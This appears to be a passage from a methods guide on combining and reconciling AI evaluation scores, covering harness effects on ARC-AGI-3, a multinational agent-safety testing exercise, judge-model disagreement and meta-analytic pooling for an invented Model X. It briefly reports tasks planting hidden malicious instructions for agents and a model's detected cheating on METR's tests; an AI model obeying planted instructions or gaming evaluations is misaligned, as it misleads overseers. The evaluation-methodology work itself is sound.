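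OpenAI had already traced some of Sol's poor performance to lost context. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff read Sol's attempts and found it working out each game afresh after every move. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an obvious interest in a higher score. It also gave no separate result for each setting, so how much each contributed is unknown. Its explanation is still persuasive, because the transcripts showed how the failure happened and ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with Astra.

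A stronger harness isn't always fairer, however. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them and the cost. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. If a harness produces a surprising gain, the analyst should try it on tasks its makers have never seen.

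### The joint exercise on agents

The pilot's benchmarks mostly have fixed answers that software can check. An agent's record is harder to grade because it includes reasoning, tool use and a final message, and any of these may be unsafe. The Network's third joint exercise dealt with this problem. UK AISI published a summary in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026.

One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants chose 156 tasks with simulated tools, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, an innocent user's request led the agent to a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions, or the request was vague enough that the agent could do harm by mistake.

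Singapore's institute ran two unnamed models as agents, Model A (large and closed) and Model B (smaller and open). Each attempted every task once in each language. Two other models, C and D, then judged the transcripts, and people with native fluency annotated them separately. A pass meant the agent had acted safely, so a high score in these tests is reassuring, whereas a high score for the invented Model X means it is good at fraud.

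| Language | Model A, passed | Model B, passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 39% | about 27% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures are averages of the results for each kind of task, weighted by the number of tasks. With 156 tasks, each score has a standard error of three to four points, so most of the differences in the middle of the table could be due to chance. Model A's deficit in Telugu is too large to be explained that way. Model A was safest in English, while Model B did best in French.

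Even the English score for Model A depends on who calculated it. Canada's chapter of the report gives 57.1%, South Korea's gives 59.5% and France's about 60%. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference. It might come from different annotators, or from how each team counted runs marked "not applicable". The discrepancy is small, about three points, but it arose even though the partners shared tasks, software and annotation guides.

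The scores also reflect both a model's willingness to refuse and its ability to act. In the Telugu fraud tasks, Model A carried out part of a harmful request in 36% of cases, compared with 14% in English. Canada's institute similarly found that agents that began a harmful task in Farsi often failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the tools. Model B also resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that it was just worse at following them. If that is right, the model will become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves. An analyst who compared only the pass rates would mistake this lack of ability for caution. South Korea's institute recommends reporting the refusal rate separately, which would remove part of the confusion.

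### When judges disagree with people

Developers and evaluators often use a language model to grade transcripts because people are slow and expensive. In the joint exercise, Model C's verdict differed from the human one in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. For Model D, the range was 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such judges can't yet reliably replace people for this kind of work.

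Some disagreements were about whether the task was harmful. The judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. Others were about how much of a malicious task an agent could carry out before it should be marked as failing. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. One judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent started the task.

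The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, which would make a model look safer than it is. But a judge can make many errors and still produce the right overall pass rate. Japan's institute compared human and AI verdicts on one model's English transcripts. On requests from malicious users, the judge passed 66% and the humans 49%. On tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the judge passed only 26% and the humans 66%. Weighted by the number of tasks, these errors cancel exactly, and the judge and the humans each passed 88 of 156. Comparing only the totals would have made the judge look perfect, so the analyst should compare verdicts one transcript at a time and separate them by kind of task.

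Human annotation is also an imperfect standard. Annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail where others wrote "not applicable". Seah and colleagues left cases marked "not applicable" out of the disagreement rate, but Australia's chapter attributes part of the disagreement in Mandarin to them. The chapter reports that Model D disagreed with the annotators on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks. The highest overall rate for any language in the main text is 41%, so the two sets of figures can't use the same definition of disagreement.

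If two evaluations used different judges, the first step is to run both judges on both sets of transcripts. If the verdicts differ, people who haven't seen them should grade a sample. The wording of the judge's instructions also needs testing. In the joint exercise, the first version described only ways to fail, and the organisers had to rewrite it to define a pass. France's institute noticed that the instructions made judges identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so it tried a version without that step.

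### Prompts, settings and broken machines

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested which settings change an agent's score. They ran two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from the benchmark Cybench and 79 from Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

The testers found no significant effect from changing the prompt, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and benchmarks. The raw averages moved a little. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt included a worked example. With so few tasks and only two alternative prompts, the testers may have missed a real effect of a few points. On SQuAD, a difference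 in prompting coincided with a gap of more than nine points in the opposite direction, with the American institute asking for reasoning and scoring highest. An analyst who suspects the prompt should test it on the benchmark in question, because neither result can be assumed to hold on another benchmark.

The work on token limits shows how a transcript can suggest the wrong cause of failure. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, because the model was mostly repeating ideas that had already failed. UK AISI's later work on cyber tasks found that stronger models gained a lot from bigger budgets, so the Model E result doesn't carry over to current systems. When a run fails at its token limit, the analyst still has to rerun it with a higher limit before concluding that the limit caused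 the failure.

Temperature, the randomness setting, affected one model much more than the other, probably Model E. The detailed analysis names Model E in several places and includes the measurements, which show its average score falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The list of key findings names Model F instead, and UK AISI's summary repeats that. Model F had extra settings that excluded unlikely words, so the same temperature allowed it less randomness. Two teams that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore not have used equivalent conditions.

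Faulty test machines may have caused some of the models' failures. A keyword search found signs of trouble, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. On one task, both models failed all ten times, and in an attempt the testers examined, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a direct result.

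The search identified failed attempts that ran into a machine fault, so the 13% and 40% figures include failures that the fault may not have caused. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would have found a way round many of these faults. Such faults can still make evaluators disagree. If one laboratory's machines can reach the internet and another's can't, the same model will appear more capable at the first. Someone should work through each suspicious task by hand, on the same machine and with the same tools as the agent.

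### Tracing the low score for Model X

In the invented case, the university group and the government institute confirm that they tested the same version of Model X and then exchange transcripts. The university's agent starts long conversations well but later contradicts the false identity it is supposed to maintain and asks questions the simulated victim has already answered. The university's harness had been deleting the early part of each conversation without summarising it.

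The university group repairs only this fault and reruns the same 100 tasks. Model X now completes 55 instead of 30. The new score is 1.4 standard errors below the institute's 64% and 0.8 below the developer's 60%, so chance could explain the remaining differences. The 30% stays in the inventory, labelled as the result from a harness that lost context. It is a fair measure of how Model X performs in software with that defect, but the university no longer uses it as its estimate of what the model can do.

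All four teams should look for the same fault in their own transcripts. If analysts investigate only the low scores, every correction will raise the combined result. They may also stop looking once the scores agree, and so miss an error common to all the evaluations. The Network suggests that teams record their methods before testing begins.

One gap remains after the repair. The outside evaluator's 44% is still 3.2 standard errors below the institute's 64%, a larger difference than chance would usually produce even when six pairs are compared. If the teams finish the checks without finding a fault, the analyst keeps both results, and the pooling calculation has to allow for heterogeneity, meaning variation between evaluations beyond chance.

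### Publishing a disagreement that survives

When a disagreement remains, the analyst should publish each result with the conditions under which it holds. For example, the analyst would report that Llama scored 82.7 on SQuAD with step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions, and 73.3 with basic instructions and no examples. ARC Prize has promised to show results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, with the conditions labelled.

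Readers also need to know which explanations the teams ruled out and which they didn't test. A note on the remaining GSM8K gap would give its size, list the parsing and token-limit problems that the institutes fixed, and say that the effect of the worked examples is unknown. Another team could then test the effect of the worked examples without repeating the other checks.

A team that corrects a score should show the old figure, the new one and the reason, as the Network did for Singapore. OpenAI's launch post for Astra was less helpful. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn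 Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that late changes are routine before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain them. Without an explanation, an outside analyst can't tell whether a revised score reflects a corrected error, a different harness or a second attempt that happened to go better.

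## Pooling scores from several evaluations

After the university group's repair, the hypothetical Model X has scores of 60%, 44%, 64% and 55% on simulated fraud tasks, and nobody knows why the outside evaluator's 44% is so low. An analyst can combine the four scores into one figure in several ways, and the right one depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| What the analyst wants to know | Results that can go in | Method |
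|---|---|---|
| How often the system succeeds under conditions like those tested | Similar tasks, the same scoring rule, comparable budgets | A weighted average, with a range for how much it varies between evaluations |
| How able the system is in general, compared with other models | Different tests that many of the same models took | Item response theory |
| What the system can do at its best | Any result that has passed the checks for cheating and faulty tasks | The strongest credible result, corrected for luck |

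### When not to pool

Most of the methods for averaging results come from medicine, where researchers combine separate trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis. The standard guide is the Cochrane Handbook. Its statistics chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), begins with a section called "Do not start here!" and allows pooling only when the studies are similar enough for an average to be meaningful. The same arithmetic and the same warning apply to success rates in AI evaluations.

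An analyst shouldn't average results obtained with safeguards on and off, or any results that differ for a known reason. GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, and their average, about 81%, doesn't describe its performance with either one. An analyst can combine different kinds of task if the question is broad enough. Deeks and colleagues note that apples and oranges can be combined in a study of fruit. Similarly, results on email fraud and phone fraud can be combined if the question is about fraud in general.

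Each set of tasks should count only once. The university group's 30% and 55% come from the same 100 tasks, so only the corrected score goes into the calculation. The formulas below assume that the teams' errors are unrelated, so they understate the uncertainty if several teams share a flaw.

### Weighting each result by its precision

The simplest average assumes that every evaluation measured the same true success rate and that the scores differ only by chance. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect model, because in medicine the quantity that each study measures is the effect of a treatment. Each score y gets a weight w equal to one divided by the square of its standard error (SE):

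w = 1 / SE²

fixed-effect mean = Σ(w × y) / Σw

SE of the mean = 1 / √Σw

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the evaluations". If one result has half the standard error of another, it gets four times the weight. These weights, known as inverse-variance weights, make the standard error of the average as small as possible.

| Evaluator of Model X (invented) | Score | Standard error, points | Share of weight, fixed-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
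|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | 3.5 | 36% | 28% |
| Outside evaluator | 44% | 5.0 | 18% | 23% |
| Government institute | 64% | 3.9 | 28% | 26% |
| University group, after repair | 55% | 5.0 | 18% | 23% |

The fixed-effect mean for Model X is 57.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from 53% to 62%. That interval is narrower than any single team's, but it is valid only if the four evaluations measured the same thing.

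### Measuring the disagreement

Cochran's Q tests that assumption for all the results at once. For each evaluation, the analyst takes the distance between its score and the fixed-effect mean, squares it and multiplies it by the weight. Q is the sum:

Q = Σ w × (y − fixed-effect mean)²

If the scores differed only by chance, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom, which is the number of evaluations minus one (k − 1). For Model X, Q is 10.9 on 3 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high only about 1.2% of the time. The outside evaluator's score accounts for 7.3 of the 10.9.

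A low Q doesn't prove that the scores agree, just as a small z doesn't prove that two scores agree. Deeks and colleagues warn that the Q test often misses real differences when there are few studies.

I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

I² here is (10.9 − 3) / 10.9, or about 73%. Roughly three-quarters of the variation in the scores comes from heterogeneity and the rest from chance. Deeks and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that 50% to 90% "may represent substantial heterogeneity", but they discourage fixed cut-offs.

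I² measures the share of the variation between scores that chance doesn't explain, though people often read it as the size of the disagreement. If each team had run ten times as many tasks and obtained the same four scores, the scores would be no further apart, but I² would rise to 97% because chance would explain less of the variation.

The size of the disagreement is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true success rates across evaluations. Its square, τ², is the between-evaluation variance. The simplest estimate, from DerSimonian and Laird, takes the part of Q that chance doesn't explain and converts it into squared percentage points:

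τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw)

If Q is below k − 1, the analyst sets τ² to zero. For Model X, τ² is 7.9 / 0.166, or about 48, so τ is about 6.9 points. Deeks and colleagues report that simulations favour two other estimators, Paule and Mandel's method and restricted maximum likelihood. Paule and Mandel's method gives a τ of 7.4 points here, so the choice makes little difference.

If the teams had pooled the scores with the university's original 30%, Q would have been about 40 and τ nearly 15 points, which shows why they investigated the gap first. Repairing one harness removed half the apparent disagreement, which no statistical adjustment could have done.

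### The random-effects mean

A random-effects model assumes that each evaluation has its own true success rate and that these rates follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The analyst adds τ² to each result's variance before calculating the weights:

random-effects weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Adding the same extra uncertainty to every result makes the weights more equal, as the table shows, so the outside evaluator's low score counts for more and the developer's score for less. The mean falls slightly to 56.2%, and its standard error roughly doubles to 4.1 points.

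The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 48% to 64%. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats τ as known. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which Deeks and colleagues generally prefer when there are more than two studies and some heterogeneity, gives 43% to 70%.

Medical researchers have often used the fixed-effect model where it didn't fit. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that hadn't used random effects and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them. An analyst should choose the model based on what is known about the evaluations, since Deeks and colleagues advise against basing the choice on a heterogeneity test. Random effects is the better default when teams build their own tasks and harnesses, because they are unlikely to have all measured exactly the same success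 rate.

The random-effects mean estimates the average correctly only if the studies' biases cancel out. This matters a lot for AI evaluations because faults in elicitation mostly push scores down. If several teams' evaluations have these faults, the pooled mean will be too low, and adding more evaluations of the same kind won't correct it.

### Why the prediction interval is so wide

The interval around the mean becomes narrower as evaluations accumulate, even if they disagree badly. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate this with two sets of data. One contains eight real trials with no measurable heterogeneity and the other 80 artificial results that vary widely, yet the two have identical means and standard errors. They propose reporting a prediction interval as well, which shows where the true success rate in one further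 comparable evaluation would probably fall:

prediction interval = random-effects mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is now the standard error of the random-effects mean. The square root combines the real variation between evaluations with the uncertainty about their average. For Model X, the square root is √(47.6 + 16.6), or 8.0 points. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has fatter tails when there are few results. Higgins and colleagues use k − 2 degrees of freedom, so with four evaluations t is 4.30 and the interval runs from 22% to 91%.

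Most of that width comes from not knowing τ, because four results are too few to show how much evaluations of this kind vary. The Q-profile method gives a 95% confidence interval for τ of about 2 to 32 points. Leaving out the outside evaluator's score lowers the estimate of τ from 6.9 points to 0.5.

Statisticians also disagree about the multiplier. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for using k − 2 degrees of freedom and notes that Viechtbauer's software uses the normal distribution by default. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom.

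| Multiplier | Prediction interval for Model X (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1.96 (normal distribution) | 41% to 72% |
| 3.18 (k − 1 degrees of freedom) | 31% to 82% |
| 4.30 (k − 2 degrees of freedom) | 22% to 91% |

With 20 evaluations and the same τ, the k − 2 interval would shrink to about 41–71%. Adding more evaluations wouldn't narrow it much further, because the remaining width would reflect real variation between evaluations.

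Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only when there are about five studies or more. With four evaluations, the prediction interval of 22% to 91% is best read as a warning that the results are little help in predicting a fifth. Using the interval as a forecast would be a mistake, as would dropping it and publishing only "56%, plus or minus 8".

As Higgins and colleagues point out, the interval also describes the true success rate in a new evaluation. An observed score would vary more because of sampling error. For a score on 100 new tasks, the range widens to about 16% to 97%.

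### Percentages near 0 and 100

Averaging raw percentages works acceptably when the scores are near the middle of the scale. But with the university's original score of 30%, the prediction interval would have run from −22% to 121%, which is outside the possible range of scores.

A common remedy is to pool on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back. Every logit converts to a value between 0% and 100%, so the interval can't extend beyond that range. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) pools AI performance scores this way and reports I², τ² and prediction intervals. For the four current scores of Model X, the logit scale gives a mean of 56.3% and a prediction interval of 24% to 84%. The choice of scale changes the mean by only 0.1 percentage points, but it changes the upper end of the interval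 by 7 percentage points.

When a model fails every task, the usual formula gives its score a standard error of zero, and therefore infinite weight. Other low scores also get too much weight. On 100 tasks, a score of 5% gets more than five times the weight of a score of 50%. Since scores near zero are common in tests of dangerous capabilities, it is better to use a method that works directly with the numbers of successes and failures.

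### Using the record of each task

If the teams share their results task by task, the analyst can fit a hierarchical model, which represents the layers in the data: attempts belong to tasks, tasks to kinds of task, and kinds of task to evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a software framework for this from UK AISI. The outcome is a count of successes, and the logit of the success rate depends on whatever the analyst wants to separate. For Model X, a simple version would be:

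logit(p) = average level + effect of the harness + the team's own deviation

The model estimates all the levels together, so information from one group influences the estimates for the others. This is called partial pooling. Higgins and colleagues give a basic version, which averages an evaluation's score with the overall mean and gives the mean a weight of SE² / (SE² + τ²). For the government institute, that weight is 0.24, so its 64% becomes 62%. The outside evaluator has a larger standard error, so its 44% moves further, to 48%. Noisier results move more because more of their distance from the others is likely due to chance.

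Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for expensive agent evaluations, where one task may cost hundreds of dollars and a team may have fewer than 20 data points. By comparison, their rule of thumb for t-tests is at least 20 to 30 data points per group. However, a more elaborate model doesn't make a small sample more informative. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Higgins and colleagues warn that even priors meant to be neutral can change the answer substantially. An analyst with four evaluations should try several priors for τ and report how much the result changes.

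The harness effect is also hard to estimate if each team used only its own harness, because analysts can't separate it from the effects of everything else the team did. Deeks and colleagues advise against using regression to explain differences between studies when there are fewer than ten. Having one team run both harnesses on the same tasks would be more useful than a better regression.

Before fitting any model, the analyst has to decide whether the result should describe only the tasks tested or also similar tasks. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has published guidance on this choice in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's *New Report* summarises the distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider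 population of similar questions).

Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of five points, because another 100 tasks might have included more of the kind it can solve. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better at the kind of work it tests. For fraud, generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant measure, since real criminals won't be doing the test tasks. The standard errors for Model X already treat its tasks as a sample.

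NIST's researchers tried hierarchical models (which they call generalized linear mixed models) on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The hierarchical models also revealed patterns that can't be seen in an average. For example, several language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about logical arguments. Their answers to each question were more consistent in the table set, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

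The extra precision depends on setting up the statistical model correctly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six language models on one benchmark, treating question difficulty as a random effect. The method can change which claims about the ranking are credible, but the paper reports that a first attempt at the analysis used the wrong random-effects structure. An analyst who uses such a model should publish the code and show the simple average next to the result.

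### Joining different tests on one scale

None of these averages makes sense for a maths test and a coding test, because 60% on one isn't the same achievement as 60% on the other. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each test's difficulty along with each test-taker's ability. The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

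Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. As capability increases, the expected score follows an S-curve, and α determines how quickly it rises in the middle. The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so a benchmark gives little information about models that are much too weak or much too strong for it.

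ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it.

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, linked by models tested on more than one. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 80% on the first and 30% on the second. The formula then puts the second benchmark about 22 points higher in difficulty. Model B is tested only on the second and scores 60%, which puts it 12.5 points above A in capability. The analyst can then predict that B would score about 93% on the first. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties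 and slopes together. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Each index value has a 90% interval, which readers often ignore. In a table of older models, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The ends of Gemini's interval correspond to expected scores of about 36% and 60% on ARC-AGI.

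The method needs several models to be tested on overlapping sets of tasks. Model X's four scores couldn't be joined this way on their own, because a low score could mean either a weak model or a hard test. If the teams also ran the same several other models on their tasks, they could estimate how hard each set was. This might be the easiest way to find out whether the outside evaluator's tasks are unusually difficult.

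### What one number hides

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, introduced the method behind the index with 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The index assumes that a single number captures a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues admit this is untrue, but the number still has some predictive value. They compared it with METR's time horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest, and report that the line explained 85% of the variation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

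The remaining errors differ by model family. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on an image-based one, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same index can therefore have quite different strengths, which matters because a risk assessment usually concerns one particular capability.

Cybersecurity shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. A developer that used the general index to judge hacking ability would be assuming that hacking ability correlates with other skills. That assumption could fail for the models that matter most, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite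 being very capable in its field.

Epoch AI rescales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at everything else. But they are useful for finding a model that is unexpectedly strong in one field.

Problems with the underlying scores also affect the index. Many scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. Ho and colleagues note that the outside scores generally come from different harnesses for different models. A general index would help to compare Model X with other agents, but the fraud tests are much better evidence about fraud.

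### When the strongest result matters more than the average

To estimate the best a system can do, an analyst should start from the strongest credible result rather than the average, because a misuser can copy the set-up that produced it. GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 5% and 71% on the buffer overflows average 38%, far below what it could do. The other results help the analyst judge how hard the strongest performance was to obtain.

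A result is credible if it has passed the checks on model version, cheating and prompt tuning. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't qualify, because METR reached it by counting detected cheating as success.

The highest of several scores is also likely to be too high, because which team comes first depends partly on luck. Suppose four teams use equally good set-ups and each score has a standard error of five points. The highest score will on average be about five points (1.03 standard errors) above the true rate. This average excess grows with the number of teams, from 0.56 standard errors with two to 1.54 with ten. It shrinks if one team's set-up is much better than the others, since that team would have come first without any luck.

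The best correction is to run the winning set-up again on new tasks and use only the new score, because luck in the first round has no effect on the second. If that isn't possible, partial pooling gives an approximate correction. It lowers the institute's 64% for Model X to 62%, though plausible values of τ give results from 58% to 64%.

A cautious analyst might prefer a lower bound, calculated by subtracting 2.24 standard errors from each score. Subtracting 1.64 would be enough for a single result, but with four scores it is more likely that at least one is high by chance. The institute's score gives a lower bound of 55%, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the best of the four set-ups succeeds on at least 55% of similar tasks.

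## Judging whether a capability threshold has been crossed

If a threshold is a score, the combined results may show whether a system has crossed it. Suppose the developer of the invented Model X had promised stronger protection for any agent that could complete half of the simulated fraud tasks. Model X crosses that threshold, because the lower bound for its best set-up is 55%. But developers usually define a threshold by what a system could do in the real world. For Model X, that might be carrying out a whole fraud, from the first message to the payment, without human help. Nobody can test this on real victims, so the analyst must infer it from tests that resemble it.

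### Updating on a test result

A finding should change the analyst's mind according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if a claim is true than if it is false. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the analyst starts with a 20% probability that Model X can carry out a whole fraud alone, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Three teams each run a test that detects the ability 70% of the time when an agent has it and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the agent lacks it.

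| Finding | Calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.316 |
| The agent succeeds, and nobody has checked how | 0.70 / 0.05 | 14 |
| The agent succeeds, and checking has cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 0.70 / 0.001 | 700 |

If the agent fails all three tests and the teams' errors are unrelated, the odds become 0.25 × 0.316³, or about 0.008. The probability falls from 20% to 0.8%.

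Now suppose the agent succeeds in one test and fails the other two. Before anyone checks the success, the odds are 0.25 × 14 × 0.316², or a probability of 26%. The team then reads the transcript, rules out shortcuts and leaked answers, and repeats the run. If the success holds up, the likelihood ratio is 700 instead of 14 and the probability rises to 95%. At least three independent failures are needed to outweigh the unchecked success, and at least six to outweigh the checked one.

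The checked success is strong evidence because few explanations for it remain besides the ability itself. A failure could be due to a weak harness, a small budget or a broken task rather than a lack of ability. The 70% detection rate already allows for these problems, so each failure lowers the odds only by a factor of about three.

The starting probability also affects the answer. With one checked success and two failures, an analyst who started at 5% would reach 79%, and one who started at 50% would reach 99%. They would still disagree, but probably not about whether to protect the system. Analysts should write down their starting probability before seeing the results and show how a higher and a lower one would change the answer.

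### Where the detection rate comes from

The detection rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation, and it depends on how far the system is above the threshold as well as on the test. In Bova and colleagues' model, the chance of detecting a crossed threshold is 1 − exp(−r × distance above the threshold) if the sensitivity of the tests, r, is constant. With r = 1.2, the tests detect 70% of systems that are one level above the threshold, 45% of those half a level above, and 11% of those a tenth of a level above.

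Failures are therefore weak evidence about a system that has only just crossed the threshold, which is when a warning would be most useful. If the detection rate were 45%, three independent failures by Model X would leave a 4.6% probability that it has crossed, instead of 0.8%.

A test may also measure the wrong skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing a substitute task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the substitute. If Model X could defraud people without maintaining a false identity for weeks, failing a test of that skill would be little evidence that it couldn't commit fraud. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review the justifications. They argue that without adequate justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's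 abilities beyond the specific tests, and regulators could require development to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, since evaluators can consult experts who know how criminals work. They see no way yet to justify these assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods that humans wouldn't consider. If an assumption is unjustified, the true detection rate could be far lower than the one the analyst uses in a calculation.

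A success, by contrast, is alarming only if the substitute task is hard enough that completing it shows the dangerous ability. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had gained access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and left out many protections that real networks have, so the success is good evidence about weak networks but much weaker evidence about hardened ones.

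When a test with a known detection rate fails to find an ability, that result is evidence that the ability is absent, and its likelihood ratio gives the strength of the evidence. Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. This is correct when nobody has run a test, but too strict as a general rule.

### When several failures share one cause

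The figure of 0.8% depends on the three teams making unrelated errors. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a flaw that makes all three tests miss the ability. Each test still detects it 70% of the time overall, so each must detect it 87.5% of the time when the flaw is absent (0.7 / 0.8). If Model X has the ability, the probability that it fails all three tests is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2016

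If Model X lacks the ability, the probability of three failures is 0.95³, or 0.857. The likelihood ratio is 0.2016 / 0.857, about 0.24, and the probability that Model X has the ability is 5.6%. That is seven times the estimate that treats the errors as unrelated, even though each test is as accurate as before.

The agent's first failure lowers the probability from 20% to 7.3%, and the second lowers it to 5.6%. The third changes almost nothing, because by then the main remaining worry is the flaw, which the third test shares. A fourth test that used a different method and didn't share the flaw would lower the probability to 1.8% if the agent failed it too.

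A simpler way to allow for shared errors is to calculate the effective number of evaluations:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of evaluations and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the results are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, the average of k results is only as precise as the average of the effective number of unrelated results. Four evaluations with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6. A hundred would count as slightly less than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

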